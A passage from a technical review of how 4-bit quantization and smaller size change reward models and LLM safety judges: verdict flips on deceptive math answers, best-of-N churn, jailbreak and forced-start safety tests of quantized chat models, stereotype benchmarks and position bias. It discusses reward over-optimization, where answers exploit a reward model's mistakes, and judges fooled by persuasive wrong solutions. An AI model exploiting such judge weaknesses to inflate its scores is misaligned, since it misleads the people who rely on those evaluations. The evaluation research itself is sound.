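If the original model was practically guessing on a pair, flipping its decision does not reduce accuracy on average. To see when flips matter, Shewale and colleagues used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

In the first test, reward models chose among 16 ordinary attempts at each of 2,319 problems. NF4 quantization turned 104 correct choices into wrong ones and 80 wrong choices into correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

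In the next test, each of 1,260 problems came with one correct solution and three wrong ones that a 7-billion-weight Qwen model had written to look convincing. The reward model failed if it ranked a wrong solution first. With round-to-nearest quantization, the four smaller Skywork models in this test made 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. The smallest model accounted for nearly half of the harmful flips, and its failure rate rose from 5.9% to 10.5%. The 8-billion-weight model showed no clear effect.

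However, the direction differed between models. The next table gives harmful and helpful flips on the persuasive answers, counted per problem for reward models and per comparison between the correct solution and a wrong one for judges.

| Measuring model | NF4, harmful : helpful | Round-to-nearest, harmful : helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Four Skywork models, 0.6B to 3B | 73 : 35 | 146 : 54 |
| Skywork model, 8B | 6 : 5 | 10 : 7 |
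| Two GRM models | 13 : 41 | 51 : 31 |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | 73 : 35 | 64 : 44 |
| Judge, Mistral-7B | 61 : 125 | 66 : 140 |

NF4 made the Skywork models easier to deceive and the GRM models harder to deceive. The two 7-billion-weight judges also moved in opposite directions under the same quantizer. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether 4-bit storage makes a judge too lenient or too strict for each model, quantizer and type of text.

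Quantization can cause more harmful flips than helpful ones without favouring wrong answers, because an accurate model has more correct decisions to flip. Across all the test data, the smallest Skywork model with round-to-nearest made 2,511 decisions inside the window, 82% of which were originally correct. Wrong decisions flipped nearly twice as often as correct ones (31% against 16%), but there were still 332 harmful flips and only 137 helpful ones.

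A stronger attacker weakened the effect. When a 32-billion-weight model wrote the wrong solutions and the experimenters kept only the three most attractive for each problem, no Skywork model showed a significant change. These wrong answers were good enough to beat the correct one even at full precision, so quantization had few correct decisions left to reverse. For safety testing, this suggests that a 4-bit judge is most likely to differ from its original on moderately deceptive replies, because the original gets blatant harm right and very well-disguised harm wrong by wide margins.

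### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers often use a reward model to pick one answer from many, a method called best-of-N. Shewale and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, then used the original reward model and its quantized version to pick from the same 64.

The Llama model whose accuracy had moved by only 0.03 points chose a different answer on 50.3% of the problems. In almost a third of those cases, two or more answers had tied for the top score, so the difference came from the rule for breaking ties. Excluding those cases, the choice differed on 34.5% of problems. The number or expression at the end of the chosen answer differed on only 4.5%.

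Five other combinations gave the same pattern:

| Reward model and quantizer | RewardBench accuracy change | RewardBench churn | Different answer chosen (ties excluded) | Different final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B, NF4 | −0.60 | 3.0% | 14.6% | 2.6% |
| GRM 2B, round-to-nearest | −0.84 | 5.0% | 22.1% | 4.2% |
| Skywork Llama 1B, NF4 | −0.03 | 4.0% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| Skywork Llama 1B, GPTQ | −4.22 | 9.2% | 42.7% | 6.6% |
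| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B, NF4 | −2.08 | 6.8% | 47.7% | 7.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B, round-to-nearest | −4.96 | 12.3% | 65.7% | 9.6% |

Many choices change because the top few of 64 answers usually have very similar scores, and a small error is enough to reorder them. In mathematics, most of these changes are harmless, since the top answers tend to be different write-ups of the same solution.

The quantized models probably chose correct answers slightly less often than the originals. With 64 answers to choose from, the original was ahead in five of the six combinations, by 0.4 to 1.2 points, but none of these differences was statistically clear. Across all the answer counts tested, only 4 of 24 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and all four favoured the original, by about one point at most.

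Shewale and colleagues recommend churn over accuracy as a screening measure because churn more closely tracks how often choices changed across the six combinations (a rank correlation of 0.89, against 0.77 for accuracy). With only six data points, that gap is weak evidence. The Llama model with NF4 is a better argument for churn, since it had by far the smallest accuracy change but still chose differently on a third of the problems.

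It is uncertain how far this carries over to safety. Two mathematics solutions with the same final result are interchangeable for most purposes, but two acceptable replies to a request about self-harm are not, because one may contain a detail that the other leaves out. The share of changed choices is 5 to 8 times as large as the share of changed final results, and it may be the more relevant number when a developer uses a reward model to pick the safest of many replies.

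### Re-scoring the close calls

If the damage is concentrated in close decisions, one remedy is to send only those to a better model. Shewale and colleagues had the smallest Skywork model, quantized with round-to-nearest, score 32 answers per problem. The full-precision 8-billion-weight model then re-scored the top-scoring answer and every answer within half a noise unit (0.5σ) of its score.

The small quantized model alone picked a correct answer on 80.0% of problems, and the large model alone on 81.8%. Re-scoring about a quarter of the comparisons with the large model raised the small model's result to 81.5%, closing 84% of the gap at about half the estimated cost of scoring everything with the large model. In a second test, re-scoring with the small model's 16-bit original recovered 80% of the one-point loss from quantization.

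A simpler rule, top-k, did slightly better. It ignores σ and has the large model re-score a fixed number of the highest-scoring answers. For the same amount of re-scoring, top-k was 0.35 points more accurate and more often selected the answer that the large model would have chosen from the full set (59.5% of problems against 56.1%). Re-scoring random answers selected that answer on 36.5% of problems. Either rule is therefore worth using, but the noise model did not improve the choice of which answers to re-score.

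The experimenters also tried to reduce the noise at its source by tuning the quantizer's step sizes to preserve margins. This eliminated a quarter to a third of the extra failures that round-to-nearest had caused on persuasive answers, but did not help with GPTQ.

### Eight bits

The changes are much smaller at 8 bits. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, built models that answer Chinese multiple-choice questions, such as whether a customer's message is urgent. These models work much like a judge that gives its verdict as a single letter. Yan and Guo compared 8-bit copies with the 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions, far more than RewardBench has.

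The two versions agreed on 98.9% of decisions at 0.8 billion weights, 99.0% at 2 billion and 99.2% at 4 billion. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 points. In the smallest model, 1,185 decisions went from right to wrong and 1,240 from wrong to right. Agreement was lowest, at around 97%, on questions that asked for a rating, because neighbouring levels on a scale often have similar probabilities. For the same reason, a judge that scores harmfulness from 1 to 10 may be less stable than a yes-or-no judge.

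Quantization caused only part of this 1%. Yan and Guo had trained their models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers usually merge into the main ones before release. Rounding during the merge flipped 0.45 to 0.68% of decisions, although merging should in theory change nothing. Their 8-bit copies also ran on different serving software from the originals. In a smaller check on 1,200 decisions with the 4-billion-weight model, changing only the software flipped 0.83% of decisions, as did changing only the precision.

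An evaluator can therefore expect roughly 0.5 to 1% of verdicts to change whenever any technical detail of the judge changes. The 4-bit churn of the largest Skywork model is 1.1 to 1.6%, not far above that level, although the two studies used different tasks.

Eight-bit quantization is not always this harmless, since the 8-bit chat model that Kübler and colleagues tested flipped 8.7% of its answers. The difference may arise because Yan and Guo's models answer in a single step, while a model that writes out its reasoning first can drift further from the original with every word. If so, judges that reason before giving a verdict would be less stable than Yan and Guo's figures suggest.

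Work on subject models shows a similar difference between 8 and 4 bits. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied language models that had acquired a preference for pandas during training. At 8 bits the preference stayed about the same. At 4 bits, a quantizer called HQQ raised the probability of answering "panda" to between 61 and 67%, while NF4 lowered it to between 28 and 30%. The two quantizers' rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%, so the size of the error is a poor guide to which way behaviour will move. The opposite effects of NF4 on different reward models are consistent with this.

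Evaluators don't always know which precision they are using. Several companies may serve the same open-weight model under one name, some in quantized form, and a routing service can send a request to any of them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that specifying only the judge's version fixes the model's name but not the system that does the scoring. In the paper's own experiments, the provider was also fixed and was recorded for every call.

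### Smaller reward models and over-optimization

A developer who needs a cheaper reward model can also use a smaller one, an approach researchers have studied for longer. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion weights) to imitate it, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models.

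The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimization, in which the answers come to exploit the small model's mistakes. For best-of-N selection, the true score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write (the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The true score peaks at d = α/2β and falls after that. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave better true scores overall.

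Later work also found that larger reward models can help, but that other factors can matter more than size. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a chat model against reward models of 7 to 72 billion weights, and the largest gave the best results. With the 7-billion-weight reward model, the chat model raised its reward by writing longer answers, which hardly happened with the 72-billion-weight one. But in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a reward model with 1.7 billion weights and carefully selected training data beat one with 70 billion on all but two benchmarks.

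In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs in which the worse answer copies the length and style of the better one but contains a planted flaw. An 8-billion-weight model scored highest, at 84%, while a 20-billion-weight model reached 80%. Size did help within the larger model's family, where the 1.8-billion-weight version reached only 70%. Some weaknesses were specific to one model. For example, a 3-billion-weight GRM model preferred the better answer only 21% of the time when the flaw was missing caveats, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

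The amount of training data also limits how hard a developer can safely optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the classic experiment with a 70-billion-weight model as the ground truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. The best achievable improvement grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons. Optimizing further than the data support brings no gain and eventually does harm.

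The effect of the language model's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models did not over-optimize more, but larger models peaked earlier in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which used judges that reason before they score. A model with 8 billion weights peaked after about 130 training steps and one with 4 billion after about 320, while those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion were still near their peak when the recorded training ended. A small judge may therefore become inadequate sooner as the models trained against it improve.

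These studies varied the reward model's size, not its precision, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains against a 4-bit copy. Gao and colleagues show mathematically that if a proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers by the proxy still improves the true score, only more slowly. Quantization error of this kind would therefore slow the improvement without reversing it. Errors that consistently favour some kind of answer are more dangerous, because training can exploit them. The results on persuasive answers suggest that some quantized models do make such errors.

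### From comparisons to safety verdicts

Nearly all the evidence on 4-bit measuring models comes from comparisons between two or more answers, and the tests of actual harm covered only mathematics. Most safety judges instead score a single reply and compare that score with a cut-off.

This difference could make safety verdicts more sensitive to quantization. If rounding lowers every score by 0.2, comparisons between answers don't change. But with a cut-off, every reply that scored less than 0.2 above it becomes "safe", and none moves the other way. If 60 of 1,000 replies lie in that range, the attack success rate falls by 6 percentage points.

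Shrinking scores would have a similar effect. On the persuasive mathematics answers, round-to-nearest quantization reduced the smallest Skywork model's margins by about 40%. Shrinkage alone never reverses a comparison, because the higher-scoring answer stays ahead. But if a safety judge's scores shrank towards zero by the same proportion while the cut-off stayed at 4, a reply that used to score 5 would score about 3 and pass as safe.

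## A 4-bit judge in studies of 4-bit models

Evaluators who study quantized chat models sometimes use a quantized judge, so both the subject model and the judge contain rounding error. The two errors come from different weights and are unrelated. As with any two subject models, the judge shrinks the measured difference between a chat model and its 4-bit copy if it errs equally on both, and can reverse that difference if it errs more on one.

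Ege Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (November 2026) is a useful case because it includes human labels for part of the data. Kaya quantized three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights and compared each copy with its 16-bit original on the same prompts. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was also stored at 4 bits. It labelled each reply as complying, partly complying, not complying or incoherent, and Kaya counted the first two as harmful. A second quantized judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled whether each reply was unsafe, which is a slightly different criterion.

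In the main test, the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. Those tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. The test measures how often the model continues to comply. In the free start, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning.

### The 8-bit null

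Kaya needed to know how often labels change for reasons unrelated to 4-bit storage. Running the same 16-bit model twice gave identical text every time, so a repeat run could not measure this. The study instead used an 8-bit copy as its null condition, because 8-bit storage changes a model so slightly that it should have no real effect. The 8-bit copies predicted harmless text almost exactly as well as the originals, but most of their replies to the harmful requests were worded differently.

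| Model | 8-bit: labels changed | 8-bit: shift in harmful rate | 4-bit: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% |

The judge was the same throughout, so these labels changed because the replies did. Chance could explain all three 8-bit shifts. Even at 4 bits, labels changed about as often as they do between two sampled runs of the same 16-bit model, which disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A changed label on one prompt is therefore no evidence that quantization had an effect, and the study relies on shifts in the overall rate.

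At 4 bits there were two such shifts, in opposite directions. With a forced start, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's responses that the judge labelled harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

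### Six points or nineteen

Kaya then labelled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which reply came from the 4-bit copy. The three sources of labels gave these shifts, in percentage points:

| Source of labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit judge | +6.2 | +0.0 | −1.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +11.0 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Human labels | +19.4 | +0.7 | −4.0 |

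All three sources agree on which model shifted. The human estimate is three times the judge's but very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

Across both versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labeled 21.1% of replies harmful, compared with 38.3% in the human labels. Of the replies the judge labeled harmful, 86 to 92% were also harmful according to the human labels. These figures imply that the judge caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. By the formula in the second section, such a judge preserves about 45% of a true gap if its error rates are the same on both versions. A measured shift of 6.2 points would then correspond to a true shift of about 14, which is well inside the human interval, so the two estimates conflict less than they first appear to.

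The human interval is wide because of how the study sampled the pairs. Human labelling is slow, so the study first used the judge's labels to sort the prompts into three groups. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled the two replies differently on 101 prompts, called both harmful on 68 and called neither harmful on 393. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in the first group but only 25 from each of the others. Each labelled pair from the "neither" group therefore represents about 16 prompts, and if Kaya finds harm only in the 4-bit reply of one such pair, the estimated shift rises by 2.8 points.

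The 101 disputed pairs contribute only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. According to the human labels, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original model's reply was harmful in 9. The other 15 points come from the 50 sampled pairs, and a net difference of about five "neither" pairs accounts for nearly all of that. The plan was to label 100 more pairs from these two groups if the judge agreed poorly with the human labels. It did, but the extra pairs were never labelled.

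The most likely reason for the undercount is that replies were cut off at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies, 85% reached that limit. Many opened with something like a refusal, began to comply, and stopped at about that point. The judge tended to count a reply only if the text already contained harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that were cut off and on 12.9% of those that ended on their own.

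Both readings of "harmful" are reasonable. The first measures what a user would receive, and the second measures whether the model complied. The cut-off probably did not create the shift, because the judge's estimate was similar when the limit was tripled on a sample of 150 prompts (+6.0 points, against +4.0 with the short limit). The study's author was the only human annotator, so the judge under-counted relative to one person's reading.

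### Whether the judge's own quantization is to blame

Neither the main text nor the appendices include a full-precision run of the same judge, so we can't tell whether quantization caused the undercount. A full-precision Qwen2.5-14B might have missed just as many harmful replies. All the experiments ran on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the judge's weights alone would take up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits.

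Other evidence suggests that quantization explains less than half of the gap. The judge's harmful rate was 17 points below the human one, and quantization cannot move a rate by more than the share of verdicts it flips. The closest judge that Shewale and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-7B, flipped about 5 to 6% of its verdicts at 4 bits. If the 14-billion-weight version flips a similar share, quantization could account for at most about a third of the gap. This is a loose estimate, because Qwen2.5-7B was choosing between two answers, and verdicts on replies that fall between refusing and complying may flip more often.

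Relabelling the forced-start replies from the originals and their default 4-bit copies with a 16-bit copy of the judge would be a direct check. It would take little compute, since there are 3,372 replies and the 16-bit judge fits on one data-centre graphics processor. Kaya published all the labels but withheld the replies because some are harmful, so another researcher would have to request them first.

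### Fake rounding errors of the same size

4-bit storage made one model comply more and another less. Each model may have a direction in which it tends to shift whenever something disturbs its weights, or the direction may depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error. Kaya distinguished between these explanations by adding simulated rounding errors to the original models.

If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. The mirror version, W − E, moves every weight by the same distance in the opposite direction. Three shuffled versions use the values in E but scramble them within each group of 64 weights, and three more use random bell-curve noise of the same overall size. Two further versions add half or twice the real error. The table gives the shift in each model's harmful or compliant rate, in points:

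| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The direction of each shift seems to depend on the specific rounding error. The effects of the fake errors averaged out to almost nothing, while the effect of the real error grew with the error's size and appeared to reverse in the mirror image. If the models simply tended to shift in one direction whatever the error, the fake errors would have shifted them the same way as the real one.

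The evidence is better for Qwen than for Llama. Neither mirror result is statistically clear by itself, but each differs clearly from the real copy's result. The three shuffled Llama versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so Llama may have some lean. Six draws are too few to settle this.

Bits per weight did not reliably predict changes in harmful rate. Two formats that both use 5.00 bits per weight gave different results for Qwen2.5-3B. Apple's MLX format raised its harmful rate by 4.1 points, while llama.cpp's Q4_K_M produced no significant shift. AWQ reproduced the Qwen shift but not the Llama one. An ordinary quality check might also have missed such changes. With half the rounding error, Llama's predictions on harmless text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

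The 4-bit judge scored all of these versions, and humans labeled only the outputs of the real 4-bit copy under a forced start. If the judge under-counts harm equally in every version, the true shifts are larger than the table shows but have the same signs. The directions of the shifts are therefore more trustworthy than their sizes.

### From chat models to judges

The experiment altered only subject models, but the same reasoning should apply to judges. A small change in a model's weights changes its output roughly in proportion. Reversing the change should then reverse the effect, and unrelated changes should average out, whether the model is writing a reply or grading one. The reward-model results fit this, since the same 4-bit method made one family easier to deceive and another harder.

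The size of the effect in chat models probably does not carry over to judges that output a single label. A chat model writes its reply token by token, and one different token near the start can turn a refusal into compliance. A single-label judge has no later text for the error to spread through. However, a judge's rounding error can affect the rate of every model in the study, while a subject model's rounding error affects only its own rate.

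The description "Qwen2.5-14B at 4 bits" therefore does not fully identify a judge. Validating one copy against human labels gives weak evidence about a copy made with different software.

### Checking with a second judge

Having a stronger model relabel the data is a cheaper check than human labelling. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied quantized copies of six chat models, with gemma3:12b as the main judge. The judge was probably quantized too, since Ollama, a program for running models locally, uses that name for a copy that is 4-bit by default. In ten cases, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points with little or no loss of text quality. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items, agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and overturned none of the ten cases.

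This is only weak reassurance, because the ten cases do not seem to rest on the judge's labels. One 3-bit copy reportedly lost 13.6 points of refusals, but the largest change the judge measured for any copy in that format was 8.2 points, below the 10-point threshold for inclusion. The reported losses probably come from a separate search for refusal phrases, so a new judge could not change them. There were no human labels to show which measure was closer to the truth.

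*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tests whether quantized models endorse stereotypes or rebut them by challenging, correcting or declining them. One part of the benchmark, CEB, gives the model an article that opens with a stereotype and asks it to continue. The other, MBTP, asks for advice, stories and posts about social groups. The subject models were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B at several levels of precision, plus a 1-bit model trained from the Qwen model. Ferrara used two unquantized judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini, and a human annotator.

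The annotator labelled 80 CEB answers from quantized Qwen models. After weighting to represent the full set, the results were:

| Label | Human | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the stereotype | 14.8% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| Rebuts the stereotype | 47% | 76% | 63% |

Claude's endorsement rate was close to the annotator's, but the sample is small enough that the true difference could be about 10 points either way. Both judges greatly overcounted rebuttals. Ferrara therefore reports only changes from full precision, measured with one judge at a time. This works best if the judge's errors stay the same as compression increases. Claude's rebuttal labels showed no trend in reliability, but the check used very few answers per model (for example, 3 of 7 were correct for one copy).

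The conclusion about moderate quantization survived the change of judge. At 4.0 bits per weight and above, endorsements changed by less than 3 points under either judge when the models answered without reasoning first. The next table shows the changes on CEB at lower precision, in points:

| Subject model | Rebuttals: Claude | Rebuttals: Gemini | Endorsements: Claude | Endorsements: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
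| Qwen, 2.79 bits | −24.8 | −23.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, 2.27 bits | −53.7 | −43.9 | +0.3 | −7.5 |
| Gemma, 2.22 bits | −27.6 | −9.8 | +16.9 | +5.0 |
| 1-bit model | −28.4 | −28.9 | +20.4 | +17.4 |

Both judges labeled fewer answers as rebuttals in all four models, and the drop remained when only answers that both labeled as rebuttals were counted. Both also labeled many more answers as endorsements in the 1-bit model. The results for Gemma depend much more on the judge, with the changes in Gemini's labels only about a third the size of those in Claude's.

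An earlier version of the study relied mainly on a small judge, Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the main subject model. On MBTP, that judge flagged stereotypes in 4.2% of answers at 5.2 bits and 7.8% in the 1-bit model, so bias appeared to nearly double. With Claude as the judge, the rate was much higher but rose proportionally less, from 23.8% to 26.6%.

On CEB, both judges in the earlier version reported more bias when Qwen was compressed from 5.2 to 2.8 bits. The small judge's rate rose from 3.5% to 21.9% and Claude's from 13.5% to 23.0%. But 26% of the answers at 2.8 bits only repeat the opening of the article, which contains the stereotype. The revised rubric counts such answers as neither endorsing nor rebutting the stereotype, and the rise disappears. The rubric changed in other ways too, so repetition may not fully explain the rise. If it does, compression changed how the subject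 model wrote, both judges scored that change as bias, and their agreement made the result look more reliable than it was.

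## What changes when the judge is a smaller model

A smaller judge may know less than the model it replaces, weigh the qualities of an answer differently, or respond more to irrelevant details. Researchers measure these differences by giving judges of several sizes the same texts. Most of these studies cover the general quality of answers, with safety as one category at most.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They tested four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion weights) and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as reference judges. The table shows how often the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges matched the human or reference label.

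| Dataset | Task | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Pick the better answer when the worse one may look attractive | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | Pick the better answer on varied everyday tasks | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | Pick the answer that users preferred | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
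| Judge's Verdict | Grade one technical answer on three levels | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

A model 19 times as large was far better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena and no better on the other two. (The drop on Judge's Verdict may be chance, given only 200 items.)

Yang and colleagues then compared neighbouring sizes and neighbouring releases with McNemar's test. After correcting for 18 tests, they found a clear gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion weights, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points.

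Even so, judges may keep improving above 4 billion weights. Between 4 and 32 billion, accuracy on LLMBar rose by 6.1 points over two steps. A step of 3 points is a net gain of 13 verdicts in 419. If 60 verdicts had changed between right and wrong, McNemar's statistic would be 2.8, below the usual cut-off of 3.84 even before any correction. The published tests do not directly compare the 4- and 32-billion-weight judges.

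### Why weak judges fall back on order and length

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases. A judge makes an error when it misjudges quality, for example by missing a wrong calculation. It is biased when something irrelevant to quality changes its verdict in a consistent direction. Two of the best-known biases are position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers.

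The two problems are connected because a fixed bonus for the first answer decides more verdicts when the judge perceives smaller quality differences. Suppose a judge perceives a difference d, the first answer's quality minus the second's, and adds a bonus b of 0.5 for coming first. It picks the first answer if d + b is above zero. A strong judge that sees a difference of 2 in favour of one answer will pick that answer in either order. A weak judge that sees a difference of only 0.3 gives the first answer a lead of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, so it picks whichever comes first.

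The bonus may come partly from how language models process text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites previous work showing that the models' attention mechanism favours earlier positions.

Length is a more useful shortcut for a judge, because humans often prefer the longer response. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that human annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons in their preference data, so a judge that only counted words would have agreed with them at about that rate. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, twelve judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and humans disappeared when the two responses had similar lengths, but grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as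 the other.

Yang and colleagues measured position bias and verbosity bias on LLMBar. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12 to 15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. To test verbosity bias, they padded answers with a fixed, harmless filler text. Their measure of this bias was 55% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax. These figures compare two model families, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from size. Across all eight judges, however, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts when the answers were swapped (a correlation of −0.96).

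Position bias explains only part of Qwen3-1.7B's errors. Its verdicts flipped on 32% of pairs when the answers swapped places. If it was right half of the time on those pairs, its overall accuracy implies that it was right on only about 45% of the rest, which is no better than guessing, perhaps because it kept choosing the more attractive answer.

The two biases also affect comparisons between subject models differently. If an evaluator randomizes the order of answers, position bias only shrinks the measured gap. Suppose 32% of a judge's verdicts depend on the order, and the judge prefers model A in 60% of the rest. The order-dependent verdicts split evenly, so A's measured share is about 57%. A preference for length can cause differential error even with random order, because it favors the model that writes longer answers in either position. Replacing a judge with a more length-sensitive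 one could therefore put a wordy model ahead of a better, more concise one.

### Harder questions, more flips

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two of its benchmarks can be used to test whether weak judges rely on answer order when they can't tell the answers apart. MT-Bench uses human preferences between ordinary chat answers, while JudgeBench uses harder items with an objectively correct choice. The table shows how often swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

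| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The weaker judges flipped much more often on the harder benchmark, while the strongest were slightly more stable there. The simple model predicts this if strong judges clearly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and weak judges barely do.

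Rerunning a judge does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself on repeated runs more than any other judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias because it favoured the same position each time.

The share of wins for the first answer can also be misleading because, as with churn and average rates, opposite preferences can cancel out. On MT-Bench, MiniMax-M2.7 chose the first and second positions almost equally often, but 18% of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped.

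A larger judge can be less consistent than a smaller one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases*, judges compared summaries and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts and 53% of those from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. Judges also differ in which position they favor. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges chose a score from a five-point list with the options in shuffled order. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option too often and Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often, while GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

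Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of the 21 judges, with correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011. This is hard to reconcile with Bellibatlu and colleagues' finding, also in MT-Bench data, that humans prefer longer answers. Judges that mostly agree with those humans should also lean towards longer answers. Norman and colleagues' method of calculating the correlation may have hidden the effect, so their result is weak evidence that verbosity bias has gone away.

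### Five votes from the same judge

An evaluator can try to compensate for a weak judge by asking it several times and taking the majority verdict. This works well if each vote is right more often than not and the errors are independent, but Yang and colleagues found that the errors of repeated Qwen3 votes on LLMBar were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

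To predict a jury's accuracy, they assumed that each pair of answers has its own probability q that a single vote will be right. The average of q is the judge's ordinary accuracy p. The correlation ρ describes how much q varies between pairs. At ρ = 0, every pair has the same q, and at ρ = 1, the judge is either always right or always wrong on a given pair. If q follows a beta distribution, the chance that k of K votes are right is

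P(k) = C(K, k) × B(k + α, K − k + β) / B(α, β)

with α = ps, β = (1 − p)s and s = 1/ρ − 1. C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of K, and B is the beta function. Adding up P(k) for every majority gives the accuracy of the jury.

For Qwen3-4B, with p = 0.617 and a correlation of 0.95, s is 0.053, α is 0.032 and β is 0.020. With five votes, all five are right 59.2% of the time, exactly four are right 1.5% of the time, and exactly three are right 1.0% of the time, so the jury is right 61.7% of the time, the same as a single vote. Five independent votes would have reached 71.1%. The five votes are unanimous on 95% of pairs, and they are all wrong on 36% of all pairs.

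This formula predicted the accuracy of the juries on LLMBar with a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points for a formula that assumes independence. The MiniMax judges' repeated votes were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still too correlated for voting to help much. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes would raise the accuracy of a 61.7% judge to only 62.1%.

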